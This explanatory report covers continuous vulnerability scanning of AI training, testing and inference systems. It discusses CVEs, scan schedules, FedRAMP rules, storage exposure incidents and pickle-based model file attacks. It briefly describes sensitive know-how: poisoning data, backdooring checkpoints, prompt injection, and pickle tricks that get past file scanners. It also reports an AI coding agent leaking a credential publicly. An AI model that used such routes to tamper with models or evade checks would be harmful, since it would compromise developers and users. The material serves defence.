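# Continuous vulnerability scanning of AI training, testing and inference systems and data recipes

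## What vulnerability scanning is and which parts of an AI system it covers

Vulnerability scanning is the automated search of computers, programs and settings for documented security flaws. An organisation that builds and runs AI models has more to scan than most, because it owns training clusters, very large datasets, stored copies of models and the servers that answer users' requests, as well as the usual laptops and web servers.

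Grzelak, Olive and Pande (2025) write in *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI* that after launch, Google continuously scans its entire infrastructure for known vulnerabilities. They list storage systems, code repositories, the systems that handle AI data, training and testing, and data recipes (the files and code that decide what goes into a training set). A Google employee's summary, chuvakin's *The Big Idea* (2025), adds that the scans cover operating systems, applications, custom code and open-source software. The stated aim is to protect models and products, and to stop the inference environment (the servers and supporting software that run a finished model) from becoming an attack surface.

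An attack surface is all the points at which an attacker can send input to a system or try to enter it. A server that takes requests from strangers always has one, but scanning can help keep it small and can find flaws that would let an attacker take control of the machine by sending it a request.

The Google paper describes a practice but gives no results, such as the number of flaws found, repair times or a comparison of systems with and without scanning. It is decent evidence of what a large AI developer thinks is worth scanning, but evidence on whether the scanning works has to come from elsewhere.

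### Vulnerabilities, CVEs and scores

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use to do something the owner does not allow. Official definitions vary. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists more than a dozen, one of which is "the inability to withstand adversity". The CVE Program's narrower definition matters more in practice because scanners rely on the program's numbering. It defines a vulnerability as a flaw in a software, firmware, hardware or service component that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, which means to read, change or stop something.

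A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public record, with a unique number, of one known vulnerability. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) discusses CVE-2023-29374, a flaw in LangChain, which is a framework that connects language models to outside data and tools. LangChain's arithmetic component used a Python command that executes text as code, so an attacker who controlled the text could run programs of their choice. The non-profit MITRE runs the CVE programme, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA is the programme's only sponsor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*.

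A CVE number is mostly a shared label. The CVE Program's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe it as a way to link databases and compare tools, and leave details of risk, impact and fixes to those databases. A separate scale, CVSS, rates severity from 0 to 10. Its base score rates only the flaw itself, so a flaw gets the same score on an isolated test machine as on a server open to the internet.

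The main reason to scan continuously is that the list of CVEs grows fast. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for the year by 13 November 2026. Another counter, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. A machine that passed its scan in spring can therefore fail in autumn even if nobody has changed it.

### One model, from raw data to answers

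A model depends on much more software than its own code. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) examines a typical set of 48 open-source projects, covering everything from data collection to serving. Together, these projects pull in 11,508 packages and roughly 392 million lines of code. Any of this code can contain a flaw, and what an attacker gains from it depends on where the flaw is.

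Building a language model starts with collection software that copies web pages, purchased feeds and internal documents into storage. An attacker who gets in, for example with a leaked password for the storage system, can steal private or licensed data, or poison it by planting material that changes how the future model behaves. Attackers may not need to break in, since Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* notes that they can pollute public web pages before anyone collects them.

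The next part is the data recipe, which consists of filters, cleaning steps and proportions. It is valuable to a competitor, and tampering with it takes little effort because one altered line can change a great deal of data. Cesarano and Monperrus note that a new routing rule in the collection software can change the make-up of a training set without changing the sources or the training code. Grzelak and colleagues add that data curation tools built in-house often lack robust security, and they want scanning teams to include these tools.

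The training run comes next. A framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow spreads the computation over many machines with expensive processors. An attacker can steal computing time, for example to mine cryptocurrency. Worse, training frameworks have legitimate functions for reading files and sending data between machines, and Google explains that malicious model code can combine the two to steal training data and credentials for other systems.

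The training run periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up). An attacker who copies the final checkpoint gets the product of the entire run, and one who alters it can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on a chosen trigger. Some file formats also let an attacker hide program code that runs when someone loads the file. Tampering with weights is hard to notice afterwards because nobody can tell how a model will behave by reading its weights, whereas an engineer can check a changed script line by line.

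Tests are a valuable target for attackers. Test results list the inputs on which a model fails, and *Threat Modeling for AI* (Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid, 2025) calls these results invaluable guides for later attacks. An attacker who can edit the results can also get a bad checkpoint approved or push the developers towards worse training settings.

The last stage is deploying and running an inference server, the program that loads the weights and produces outputs. An attacker can steal users' prompts, the weights and any passwords on the machine, or swap the model file during deployment. If the service is public, this is also the stage that must accept input from anyone.

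The stages depend on one another, so damage at one can spread to others. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues describe how control over one asset usually gives an attacker weaker, less direct control over whatever developers build from it. For example, an attacker with free write access to a training set can influence the model but can't set its weights. Developers also often feed logs and user ratings from live systems back into training, so a break-in at the inference server can affect the next model as well. A scan that covers only the public-facing parts of the system therefore misses most of the routes to the model.

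### The main kinds of scan

No single tool covers all of this, but five kinds of scan together cover most of it. They differ in the access they need.

| Kind of scan | What goes in | What comes out | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network probe | A range of network addresses | Machines that answer, their open ports, the programs behind them and suspected flaws | Machines that are off or behind a firewall |
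| Agent on the machine | A small program with administrator rights on each machine | Missing patches and bad settings, including flaws that only a local user could exploit | Every machine without the agent |
| Image scan | A container image, the packaged files from which a container starts | Packages in the image that have known flaws | Anything that changes after the container starts |
| Code analysis | Source code | Lines that match a dangerous pattern | The settings and surroundings of the program in real use |
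| Configuration check | A system's settings and a written policy | Departures from the policy | Flaws in the code of a program with perfect settings |

Network probing is the oldest scanning method and the closest to what an attacker does. NIST's *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008) describes the steps. The scanner sends packets to each address and notes which ports (numbered entry points for network traffic) respond. It connects to those ports and collects clues about the program behind each one, often from the greeting the program sends, which may include a name and version number. It then compares the clues with a database of known flaws. An administrator can change the greeting, so it may mislead the scanner. Some scanners also send a harmless test message that only a flawed program would answer in a certain way.

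An agent reads the machine directly instead of guessing, which is why NIST credits local scanning with more detail. But someone has to install the agent, and customers of managed container services have no access to the underlying machines. Help Net Security's *Intruder expands cloud security with agentless container image scanning* notes this limit and describes one vendor's alternative, which is to scan the stored image. This works well as long as people remember that a container can change after it starts. If it downloads a new package or model file, it no longer matches the scan.

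Code analysis and file scanning have a different problem, because flaws often lie in how developers combine components. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) traced 16,977 vulnerable models to the software that uses them and found about 21,000 references in more than 5,000 repositories. Many developers relied on the framework's default security settings or switched safeguards off. The study concludes that scanning the stored files alone is insufficient, and proposes better analysis of the code around them. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) is more sceptical of analysis tools, arguing that they miss the day-to-day security problems AI developers run into. It looks for those problems in developers' own discussions.

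Nearly all kinds of scanning share some limits. Scanners that compare systems with a database miss any flaw the database lacks, so an out-of-date database can make a vulnerable system look clean. Scanners also raise false alarms, and NIST says a person with the right expertise should interpret the output. They also tend to judge flaws one at a time. For example, a scanner might rate as minor both a test server that exposes a settings file and a storage account with broader permissions than it needs. But if the file contains the account's password and the account can read checkpoints, an attacker could use the two flaws together to steal the model.

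### Vulnerability management and the teams around it

A scan does not fix the flaws it finds. According to the UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Vulnerability scanning tools and services*, scanning reduces risk only as part of a larger programme that finds and groups the organisation's systems, detects flaws, ranks them, gets them repaired and gives outside researchers a way to report more. This continuing work is called vulnerability management.

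Grzelak and colleagues place vulnerability management, which deals with known flaws whether or not anyone has attacked them, beside three other functions. Detection and response staff watch for signs of attacks that have already got past the defences, such as odd traffic or unexplained file changes, and then contain the intruder. Threat intelligence staff study attackers' motives and current techniques. Red teams attack their own organisation, with permission, to find out whether the defences and the people watching them are good enough.

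In Google's description, the functions keep giving each other work. Suppose the intelligence staff learn that attackers are entering training clusters through a job-submission page that requires no password. The red team tries the same thing on the company's own clusters and gets into one. The vulnerability team then writes an automatic test for that page and runs it on every cluster, and the owners fix whatever it finds. The detection staff, who now know what such an intrusion looks like, add an alarm for it in case the scan misses a cluster. This example is invented, but the order of steps follows the paper. Repair, which Google calls remediation, covers findings from all four functions.

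Automatic scans also help the red team by catching the common flaws, which leaves it more time for attacks that nobody has written a test for. The NCSC makes the same case for paid penetration testers, whose work it rates well above automated scanning for breadth and depth. The argument is sensible, though neither source gives a figure for the time saved.

### Software flaws and model behaviour

People also use "vulnerability" to mean a model's tendency to do what it shouldn't when someone words a request cleverly. The best-known case is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads, such as an email it has to summarise. The scans in the table above do not test for this, because they compare software, code and settings with known faults. A model that follows a hidden instruction may be running on fully patched software with correct settings. Testing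 the model itself is also harder to automate. Grzelak and colleagues note that the same prompt can produce different answers at different times, and that good behaviour on a sample of inputs cannot rule out bad behaviour on others, so they rely more on red teams for testing models.

The CVE system draws roughly the same line. OpenAI (2025), in its policy for assigning CVE numbers to its own products, excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), hallucinations, policy bypasses and misconfigurations. It also generally excludes flaws on its own servers, so a customer who scans only for CVEs will learn little about a hosted service. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a CVE should point to a specific thing that someone can fix, whereas nearly every model is open to adversarial prompts. NVIDIA allows one possible exception,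 for a model that an attacker has poisoned, because the bad weights are a particular file that people can track. Minutes of the CVE Board report a similar view from its AI working group, which finds that most issues arise in the applications of models.

Records from 2021 to 2025 mostly fit this picture. In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) used a set of AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVEs and found that 1.57% concerned AI. Ordinary flaws in AI software, the kind that scanners handle, made up 1.05% of the total, twice the 0.52% for attacks on the models' behaviour. These figures don't show which kind attackers use more, and they undercount behavioural problems because most of those never get a CVE number. Smith and Ingram argue, on other grounds, that ordinary cyber attacks on AI systems are often more practical than the mathematical attacks in the research literature,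 provided that the attacker already has some access.

Some cases don't fall clearly on one side of the line, however. In the LangChain case, an attacker could get in through a prompt, but the flaw was in the code that ran the result. A database of CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre, lists a prompt-injection flaw in GitLab, a platform for storing and managing code. The flaw affects versions from 16.0 until the fix in 17.6.5, along with some later ones. A scanner that finds version 17.6.2 can flag it from the version number, without sending the model a prompt. Upgrading to a fixed version removes the warning, whether or not a differently worded prompt would still work.

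## Listing the systems to scan and deciding how often to scan them

A scanner only checks the systems on its list, so someone has to make the list first. Grzelak and colleagues recommend a central inventory of tools, datasets, models and infrastructure that records the intended use of each and how they depend on one another. For everyday scanning, it also helps to record when each system was last confirmed to exist and who will fix it, because findings without an owner tend to sit in a queue.

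### Where the list comes from

Cloud account records are the easiest place to start. A cloud provider tracks what it rents out for billing, so it can list every machine, disk and storage area in an account. But this only works for accounts the security team knows about. If a research team rents GPUs (the processors that do most AI computation) from another provider on a company credit card, the company's only record of them may be an expense claim.

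Inventories can also miss short-lived machines. Teams often rent GPU machines for a few hours, while many inventories take a snapshot once a day. A machine that starts at a random time and runs for six hours has a one-in-four chance of being up when the snapshot runs. Reading the provider's log of created and deleted machines catches all of them, but often too late to scan the machines themselves.

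Cluster schedulers such as Slurm and Kubernetes, which assign jobs to machines, have a better record of what ran where. They record the machines in the cluster and who used them, and Kubernetes also records which container image each job started from. They don't record what people install afterwards. A notebook, an interactive page in which researchers run code piece by piece, may be recorded as one long job even if its user has added a dozen packages by hand.

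Container registries store images, and model registries store versions of models, ideally with a link to the training run behind each one. Both contain only what people choose to put there, so they miss public models that an engineer downloads straight into a home directory and the intermediate checkpoints that training jobs usually write to shared storage. Registries also keep old images that nobody runs any more, which can make the problem look bigger than it is.

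Network probing doesn't require systems to be registered, so it is the best of these methods for finding an inference server that a research team set up on its own. It misses machines that are off or firewalled, and programs that accept connections only from their own machine, as Jupyter notebooks and Ollama servers do by default. Changing one setting can open these programs to the network, so a clean result from last month is weak evidence that nothing is exposed today.

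Comparing the lists is often more useful than perfecting any one of them. Suppose the cloud records list 640 running machines, but scanning agents have reported from only 610 of them in the past day. The other 30 have a broken agent or never had one, and someone can check them. If an agent reports from a machine that isn't in any known account, that suggests there is an account nobody told the security team about. Comparing lists can't reveal a system that is missing from all of them, and estimating how many such systems exist takes other methods.

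### Bills of materials

Finding the machines that contain a flawed library requires a record of their software as well as a list of the machines. A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components and versions in a piece of software. A build tool can write one while it assembles a container image, or a scanner can produce one later by reading the image's package records. When a new CVE affects certain versions of a library, a search through the stored SBOMs finds the images that contain them.

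Grzelak and colleagues want organisations to catalogue the third-party code in their AI infrastructure as fully as possible and connect the catalogue to vulnerability management. Nobody could do this by hand for a system with thousands of packages.

Software bills of materials often omit code that has no package record, such as a C++ library compiled into a larger program or a file copied from another project. They also describe an image rather than a running machine, so the security team has to combine them with the scheduler's records to find where a flawed version is running.

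The two main formats for software bills of materials, CycloneDX and SPDX, now cover models and datasets as well as software. CycloneDX added them in version 1.5 (2023) and SPDX in version 3.0 (2024). A model's entry can list the datasets used to build it, the model it was adapted from, and a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. If a public dataset turns out to contain poisoned examples, the bills of materials can show which models need attention.

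Model bills are less dependable than software bills, however, because people type in much of the information. An auditor can check a software bill by scanning the image again, but cannot recover a full list of training datasets from a model's weights. Scanners can also match few entries to known vulnerabilities, since CVE numbers seldom cover models or datasets. For now, a model bill mainly helps trace damage after someone has found it.

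### What "continuous" can mean

Very little scanning is literally continuous. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that certifies cloud services for government use, prefers "persistently", defined as firm, steady repetition that may include waiting periods. It notes that federal security policies have historically misused "continuous" to mean this. Anyone who reads that a company scans continuously should therefore ask what starts a scan.

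Scans usually run on a fixed schedule, such as every night or every month. Scheduled scans find both new flaws and changed settings, provided that the scanner can detect them, but a flaw that appears just after one scan goes undetected until the next.

A change, such as adding a machine or deploying a new image, can also trigger a scan. These scans catch problems that the change introduces, often within minutes, but they miss newly published flaws in the software of machines that haven't changed.

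The third approach is to compare a stored inventory with each new CVE, without scanning the machines. It is fast and uses no GPU time. But it depends on an accurate inventory and on a CVE record that names the right versions, and it misses bad settings, which generally have no CVE number. I would use all three approaches, because matching works well for new CVEs, change-triggered scans work well for new systems, and a slower full scan can find errors in the inventory.

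### How much faster scanning helps

If scans run every T days and new flaws enter the scanner's database at an even rate, the delay between a flaw's entry and the next scan ranges from almost zero to almost T days, with a mean of T/2.

Two other delays count as well. The vulnerability feed, which supplies the scanner with new flaws, takes F days to include the flaw, and the owners take R days to fix it after the scan:

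**Mean exposure window = F + T/2 + R**

With a one-day feed delay and a 14-day fix, the results are as follows.

| Time between scans | Mean wait for a scan | Mean exposure | Longest exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 15 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 18.5 days | 22 days |
| 1 day | 0.5 days | 15.5 days | 16 days |
| 1 hour | about 1 minute per 2 minutes of interval, or 0.02 days | 15.02 days | 15.04 days |

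The feed delay and the fix together take 15 days, so no scanning schedule can reduce exposure below that. Moving from monthly to weekly scans cuts average exposure by 11.5 days, and moving from weekly to daily cuts it by another three. Going from daily to hourly saves less than half a day, so shortening the fix by one day would help more. If the feed updates once a day, rescanning an unchanged machine between updates finds nothing new.

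The benefit of more frequent scanning also depends on how fast the organisation fixes vulnerabilities. If a fix takes two days, moving from monthly to daily scans cuts the mean exposure from 18 days to 3.5. If a fix takes 90 days, the same change only cuts it from 106 days to 91.5, which is hardly worth the effort.

The formula is optimistic in some ways. It counts time from when a flaw becomes public, although attackers may have known about it earlier, and it assumes that every scan works. If one scan in five fails at random, the mean wait grows by a quarter of the interval, which is 7.5 days for monthly scans but only six hours for daily ones.

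Inventory matching removes most of the T/2 term, but only for software that the inventory lists correctly. Suppose it misses one affected machine in ten and a monthly scan is the fallback. Nine machines then have almost no wait, and the tenth waits 15 days on average. The mean wait is about 1.5 days, but an attacker may need only the tenth machine.

### FedRAMP's detection rules

FedRAMP sets a schedule for cloud services sold to the US government, including those from AI companies. Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, reported in November that Perplexity was the first company to gain full Class C certification under the programme's newer process. The classes run from A, which gives government customers minimal assurance, to D, which gives the most. Class C is close to the old "moderate" level.

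The intervals below come from FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) and are the longest gaps it recommends between checks.

| What the provider scans | Class A | Class B | Class C | Class D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems likely to drift | 3 months | 1 month | 14 days | 7 days |
| Systems unlikely to drift | 6 months | 6 months | 1 month | 1 month |
| Samples of similar machines | 14 days | 7 days | 3 days | 1 day |

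Drift means changes that move a system away from its intended and assessed state, such as new software, altered settings or extra privileges. A research cluster where users install their own packages is more likely to drift than an inference server that always starts from the same locked-down image.

All the intervals in the table are "should" rules, but detecting vulnerabilities persistently is a "must". Some checks on the status of machines are also compulsory. Under 20x, the newer process based on measured outcomes, Class B providers must verify their machines every seven days and Class C providers every three. Under Rev5, the older process based mainly on documented plans, Class C and D providers must do so monthly. FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications on 11 June 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026).

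Providers must also treat a failure of their detection process as a vulnerability, so a scanner that has silently stopped working belongs on the list of things to fix. They should not weaken a system's security to make it easier to scan, which would rule out opening a firewall wide to let the scanner in. They also should not start new machines that have flaws listed in the KEV catalog, CISA's list of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited.

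On 10 June 2026, CISA (2026) issued a directive that requires federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them defer lower-risk ones. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* reports that CISA cited AI's effect on the number of flaws people find and the shrinking time available to fix them. Six days later, FedRAMP (2026) called the monthly scanning process that most Rev5 services followed "insufficient" and brought the new rules forward from 1 June 2027 to 7 December 2026.

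The December date applies to both new and existing certifications. Services that are not ready can keep their certification until 7 March 2027 under a corrective action plan, with notice to all agencies. After that, FedRAMP will revoke it. As of 1 December, FedRAMP's list of public notices showed no postponement.

FedRAMP's verdict on monthly scanning is a policy judgement, and the notice contains no data on break-ins or detection times. The new rules still allow monthly scans for drift-prone systems in Class B and stable ones in Classes C and D. They add frequent sampling between full scans and more attention to which flaws an attacker can reach. The rules apply to a particular cloud service, so a company's certification may not cover a training cluster outside that service.

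It is hard to judge whether providers will be ready. FedRAMP (2026) reported that 652 services, or 99%, responded to a test in July. The test's form asked them to confirm that they would adopt the rules by December, so the responses are promises and don't show that the providers' scans work.

### Scanning busy GPU clusters

Frequent scanning has little effect on an office laptop's performance but can significantly slow a training cluster. NIST (2026) recognises this problem in its security guidance for high-performance computing, which adapts 60 standard controls and which NIST describes as "performance-conscious".

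In many large training runs, the machines exchange results after every step, so one slow machine delays all the others. Scanning machines one after another can therefore waste more GPU time than scanning them all at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that a run uses 1,000 machines with eight GPUs each, and a 15-minute scan slows a machine by 5%. Scanning all the machines at once wastes the equivalent of 100 GPU-hours. Scanning them one after another slows the whole run for 250 hours and wastes the equivalent of 100,000 GPU-hours. However, a simultaneous scan could overload shared storage.

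Sampling is one way to reduce the load. FedRAMP allows it for effectively identical machines unless it would make detection less efficient or effective. Walker, Dessouky and Stradling (2025), in *Pragmatic Security Audits*, describe sampling on a supercomputer that was close to launch. They picked one example of each configuration, such as login machines, compute machines and network switches. On each, they compared installed software with the vendor's list of known flaws, checked settings against a security benchmark, and looked for open ports. Their worked example has 12 configurations in each of three environments and three scans per configuration, for a total of 108 scans. Scanning one machine takes about 15 minutes, and machines can run scans in parallel.

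Scanning one machine per configuration is enough only while the others are identical to it. If 20 machines in a group of 2,000 have drifted from the shared configuration, a single random pick has a 1% chance of finding one of them, and scanning the same convenient machine every time does not improve the odds. A random sample of 100 has about a 64% chance, and drawing a new sample every day raises that to about 95% after three days.

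The gap between jobs is another good time to scan, because the machine is idle. In Dark Reading's *Security Is a Second-Class Citizen in High-Performance Computing*, NIST's Yang Guo names securing containers and cleaning compute machines as the top priorities on these shared systems. A scheduler can run a short check as part of that cleaning and keep any machine that fails out of service.

Scanning images before they run avoids most of the load on the cluster. If 1,000 machines start from the same 12 images, the security team can scan those 12 files on an ordinary server and block any image with a serious flaw. This works best when engineers never edit running systems, because the systems then continue to match the scanned images. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) call for redeploying version-controlled resources instead of editing running systems where reasonable.

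An image scan does not cover the host machine, including its operating system, firmware and GPU driver, so those still need to be checked on the machine itself. During a long training run, a container that started six weeks ago still has its original packages, even if the registry has held a repaired image for a month. To use the repaired image, the team has to stop the run, start the new image and resume from the last checkpoint, which loses any computation done since that checkpoint.

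## Scanning storage and stored model files

The machines in a training cluster read datasets from shared storage and write logs and checkpoints back to it. Attackers can therefore steal a model if a storage setting is wrong, even when every machine is fully patched. A storage scan mostly checks who can read, change or delete files, and then whether any files are dangerous to open.

### Checking who can reach the files

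Cloud providers store files in buckets, which are named storage areas that programs reach over a network. Several layers of settings control who can open a file, such as a rule for the whole account, a policy on the bucket and sometimes permissions on the file itself. A scanner can read these settings and work out their combined effect, or it can request a file from outside without logging in. The outside test shows what a stranger could access, but it only covers buckets whose names the scanner has. Both checks take few enough resources to run together.

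Some buckets are meant to be public, because AI developers publish datasets and models. If a scanner flags every public bucket, people soon stop reading the alerts. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* recommends a separate storage account for anything an organisation shares with outsiders. The scanner can then treat public access to any other account as a fault.

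Other kinds of storage need different checks.

| Where the files are | What to check | What is easy to overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Buckets | Public reading, listing and writing | Sharing links that work even when the bucket is private |
| Databases | Login requirements and the network addresses that can connect | Test copies and databases that hold only logs |
| Backups and disk snapshots | Who can copy or restore them | Old passwords and files that people have since deleted |
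| Shared file systems | Which machines can connect, and folders that every user can change | A user on one machine posing as another user |

The last risk is that someone with administrator rights on one machine can pose as a colleague and copy that colleague's checkpoints. This can happen because many clusters share files through NFS, which in its basic mode trusts each machine to report which user is making a request. Correct folder permissions don't prevent this, so the scan also has to check how the file system identifies its users.

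Missing encryption is easy to detect but often matters less than who has permission to read the files. The large cloud providers encrypt stored files by default, which protects against someone who steals a disk. But the storage service decrypts a file for anyone with permission to read it, so this encryption doesn't protect files whose read permissions are too broad. Encryption helps more if readers also need separate permission to use the decryption key. Unencrypted disks and backups in an organisation's own buildings are still worth finding.

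Stored files can also contain passwords and access keys. Secret scanners look for the patterns that many kinds of key follow, and some then test whether a key still works. At 500 megabytes a second, one scanner needs about 21 hours to read 38 terabytes and 23 days to read a petabyte, so it makes sense to start where secrets tend to collect, such as logs, settings files, notebooks and backups of home directories. If outsiders could have read a key, its owner has to cancel it, because a copy could still work after the file is deleted.

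### Microsoft's sharing link

In July 2020, Microsoft's AI researchers put a storage link in a public GitHub repository for downloading image-recognition models. The link contained a SAS token, a signed piece of text that gives access to anyone who has the link. The person who creates a token chooses which files it covers, what its users can do and when it expires. This one covered the whole storage account and allowed full control, including deleting and overwriting files. It was due to expire in October 2021, but someone extended it to 2051 the day after the expiry date.

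Wiz, a cloud-security company, found the link in June 2023 while searching the internet for misconfigured storage. The account held 38 terabytes of private data, including backups of two employees' workstations. The backups contained passwords, private keys and more than 30,000 internal messages. Microsoft cancelled the token two days after Wiz reported it. Microsoft (2023) found that the link exposed no customer data.

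An attacker could also have tampered with the models. They were in a format based on pickle, which can run code when someone loads a file, so a changed model could have infected the computer of anyone who loaded it. Neither company reported that anyone had done this.

A check for public buckets would have passed the account because it was private. An inventory of tokens would not have helped either, because a user's browser creates this kind of token with the account's key, and Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, keeps no record of it. Azure's storage logs can show when a token is used, but only if logging is on for that account, and the cost of logging rises with the number of requests.

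Searching published code for such tokens does work. Microsoft was already doing this, and its scanner had found this link, but the company had wrongly dismissed the finding as a false alarm. More frequent scans would not have helped, but a rule requiring a second person to approve the dismissal of any full-control token might have helped.

Microsoft now recommends that each token give access to as few files as possible and expire within an hour. It also recommends tying tokens to a policy on the server, so that an administrator can cancel them without replacing the key to the whole account. An hour is too short for a public download link, so a separate account, as Wiz suggests, is better for published models.

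### DeepSeek's open database

The exposure at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, was simpler. Wiz listed about 30 of the company's internet-facing addresses and found nothing alarming on the ports that websites normally use. It then tried other ports and, on two of them, found a database that required no password. One table held over a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys in plain text. Anyone who connected could also run commands on the database. Wiz says it found the database within minutes, and that DeepSeek closed the exposure promptly after hearing about it.

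A scan for CVEs alone would probably have missed this exposure. A network probe of every port on every company address would have found it, and so would a configuration check for databases that accept connections without a login. Either check might still have missed it if run only monthly. The log entries began on 6 January 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported the exposure on 31 January, so if the database went online when its logs began, it was open for less than a month.

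### Exposures in 2026

Similar mistakes still happen. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews found an open storage bucket belonging to 302.ai, which offers access to many companies' AI models. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that it held 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 AI chat logs with personal information. *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) adds that the files included business documents, and *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* (Fadilpašić, 2026) gives a slightly higher count. Nobody has confirmed that a malicious outsider got in. If the bucket was as open as these reports suggest, a single request without a login would have revealed it.

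An incident at Together AI, a company that runs open models for customers, shows why stored prompts should be scanned for secrets too. According to TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples*, an AI coding agent put one of the company's credentials in a public code repository. An outsider used it to download samples of customers' prompts from June and July 2026, then tested secrets found in them, evidently passwords or keys that customers had pasted into their requests. The leaked credential therefore put other organisations' systems at risk, and scanning Together AI's code alone couldn't have shown the extent of that risk.

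### How loading a pickle file can run code

Model files need checking even when their permissions are right, because some formats can contain programs. The best known is pickle, Python's standard way of saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and Python runs them when it loads the file, a step called deserialization.

The loader keeps a stack, a pile of items on which the last one added is the first one removed. Loading a model goes roughly like this:

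1. Some instructions put simple data, such as numbers and text, on the stack.
2. An import instruction names a Python function. The loader finds that function on the machine and adds it to the stack.
3. More instructions add the inputs for the function.
4. A call instruction removes the function and its inputs from the stack, runs the function and puts the result back.
5. A stop instruction ends the process, and the loader returns the top item as the finished model.

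The function in step 2 might rebuild a table of weights in a harmless file, or pass a command to the operating system in a malicious one. A basic pickle loader handles both the same way. The command runs with all the rights of the program that loads the file. It can finish before anyone queries the model, so testing the model's answers afterwards is too late to stop it.

A pickle can also change objects that already exist in the running program. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *DITTO* that attackers can use this to change which function a later instruction calls. A scanner that reads each instruction separately may not recognise the changed call.

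Pickle remains common despite these risks. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. They found pickle-based models in 929 of them (9.3%). The publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular of these models had 7.2 million downloads a month.

### Safetensors and restricted loading

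Safetensors is a model format that stores only weights and metadata, such as the name and shape of each table of numbers. A file starts with a short index, followed by the numbers. The loader uses the index to find each table and copies it into memory. The format has no instructions for importing or calling functions, so by design, opening a file doesn't run code. The loader could still have a bug, and an attacker could still change the weights to alter the model's behaviour.

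Converting old pickle files removes the problem for every later user. But the conversion has to load the pickle, so it should run on an isolated machine with no passwords or network access. Training checkpoints are harder to convert because they often contain Python objects besides weights.

Another option is to restrict which functions the loader may call. PyTorch has a weights-only mode that permits a short list of functions and refuses the rest. The developers of vLLM, a widely used inference server, turned this mode on to fix a flaw in how the server loaded models. But according to GitLab's *GHSA-ggpf-24jw-3fcw* (2025), the fix failed on PyTorch versions before 2.6.0 because the mode itself was flawed. A scan therefore needs to check the PyTorch version as well as whether the mode is on.

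Restrictions also block harmless models. *PickleBall* (2025) proposes a tool that reads a library's source code to find which functions each kind of model needs. In tests it blocked all 84 malicious models, but also 51 of 252 harmless ones. People who can't load a model they need may turn the restriction off.

### How model-file scanners work

Most scanners read a pickle file's instructions without running them. They find the functions the file would import and compare them with a list. ModelScan uses a list of forbidden functions, Fickling uses a list of allowed ones, and PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines the two.

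A list of forbidden functions is never complete, because Python and its add-on libraries contain many functions that can do the same job. A list of allowed functions catches unfamiliar attacks but also flags any harmless model that needs an unlisted function. Some functions belong on neither list. Python's `getattr`, for example, fetches a named part of an object. Many harmless image-recognition models need it, but an attacker can use it to reach a dangerous function.

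Newer tools look at what the file does with a function. DITTO, the scanner from Qin and colleagues, simulates the loading process, records the suspicious steps and uses a language model to check whether they look like normal rebuilding of the model. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) introduces ModelShield, which actually loads and runs the model in an isolated environment. It monitors the model's requests to the operating system, such as opening a password file and then sending data to an outside address.

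### What the measurements show

Two 2026 studies tested several of these tools. Ali and Case used the 336 files from the PickleBall study, and Qin and colleagues used 1,051 files, including nearly all of those 336.

| Tool | Method | Malicious files caught, 336-file test | Harmless files flagged, 336-file test | Malicious files caught, 1,051-file test | Harmless files flagged, 1,051-file test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
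| ModelScan | Forbidden list | 89% | 6% | 92% | 5% |
| PickleScan | Both lists | 94% | 6% | 100% | 29% |
| Fickling | Allowed list | 2% | 100% | 99% | 99.5% |
| ModelAudit | Forbidden list and known patterns | 98% | 36% | not tested | not tested |
| ModelShield | Running the model | 56% | 0% | not tested | not tested |
| DITTO | Simulation and a language model | not tested | not tested | 100% | 0.7% |

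The larger test counts only files that a tool managed to scan. PickleScan's 100% detection rate leaves out at least seven malicious files that it couldn't open, and counting those as misses lowers the rate to 92% at best. ModelScan failed to scan about a fifth of all the files.

The studies also report different results for the same tools. The published totals imply that PickleScan flagged about 95 harmless files from the shared set in one study and 16 in the other. *PickleBall* reports no false alarms for ModelScan on files where Ali and Case counted 16, although both studies found nine misses. The tool versions or the rules for counting a warning probably differed. An organisation choosing a scanner should test it on its own models, with the settings it plans to use.

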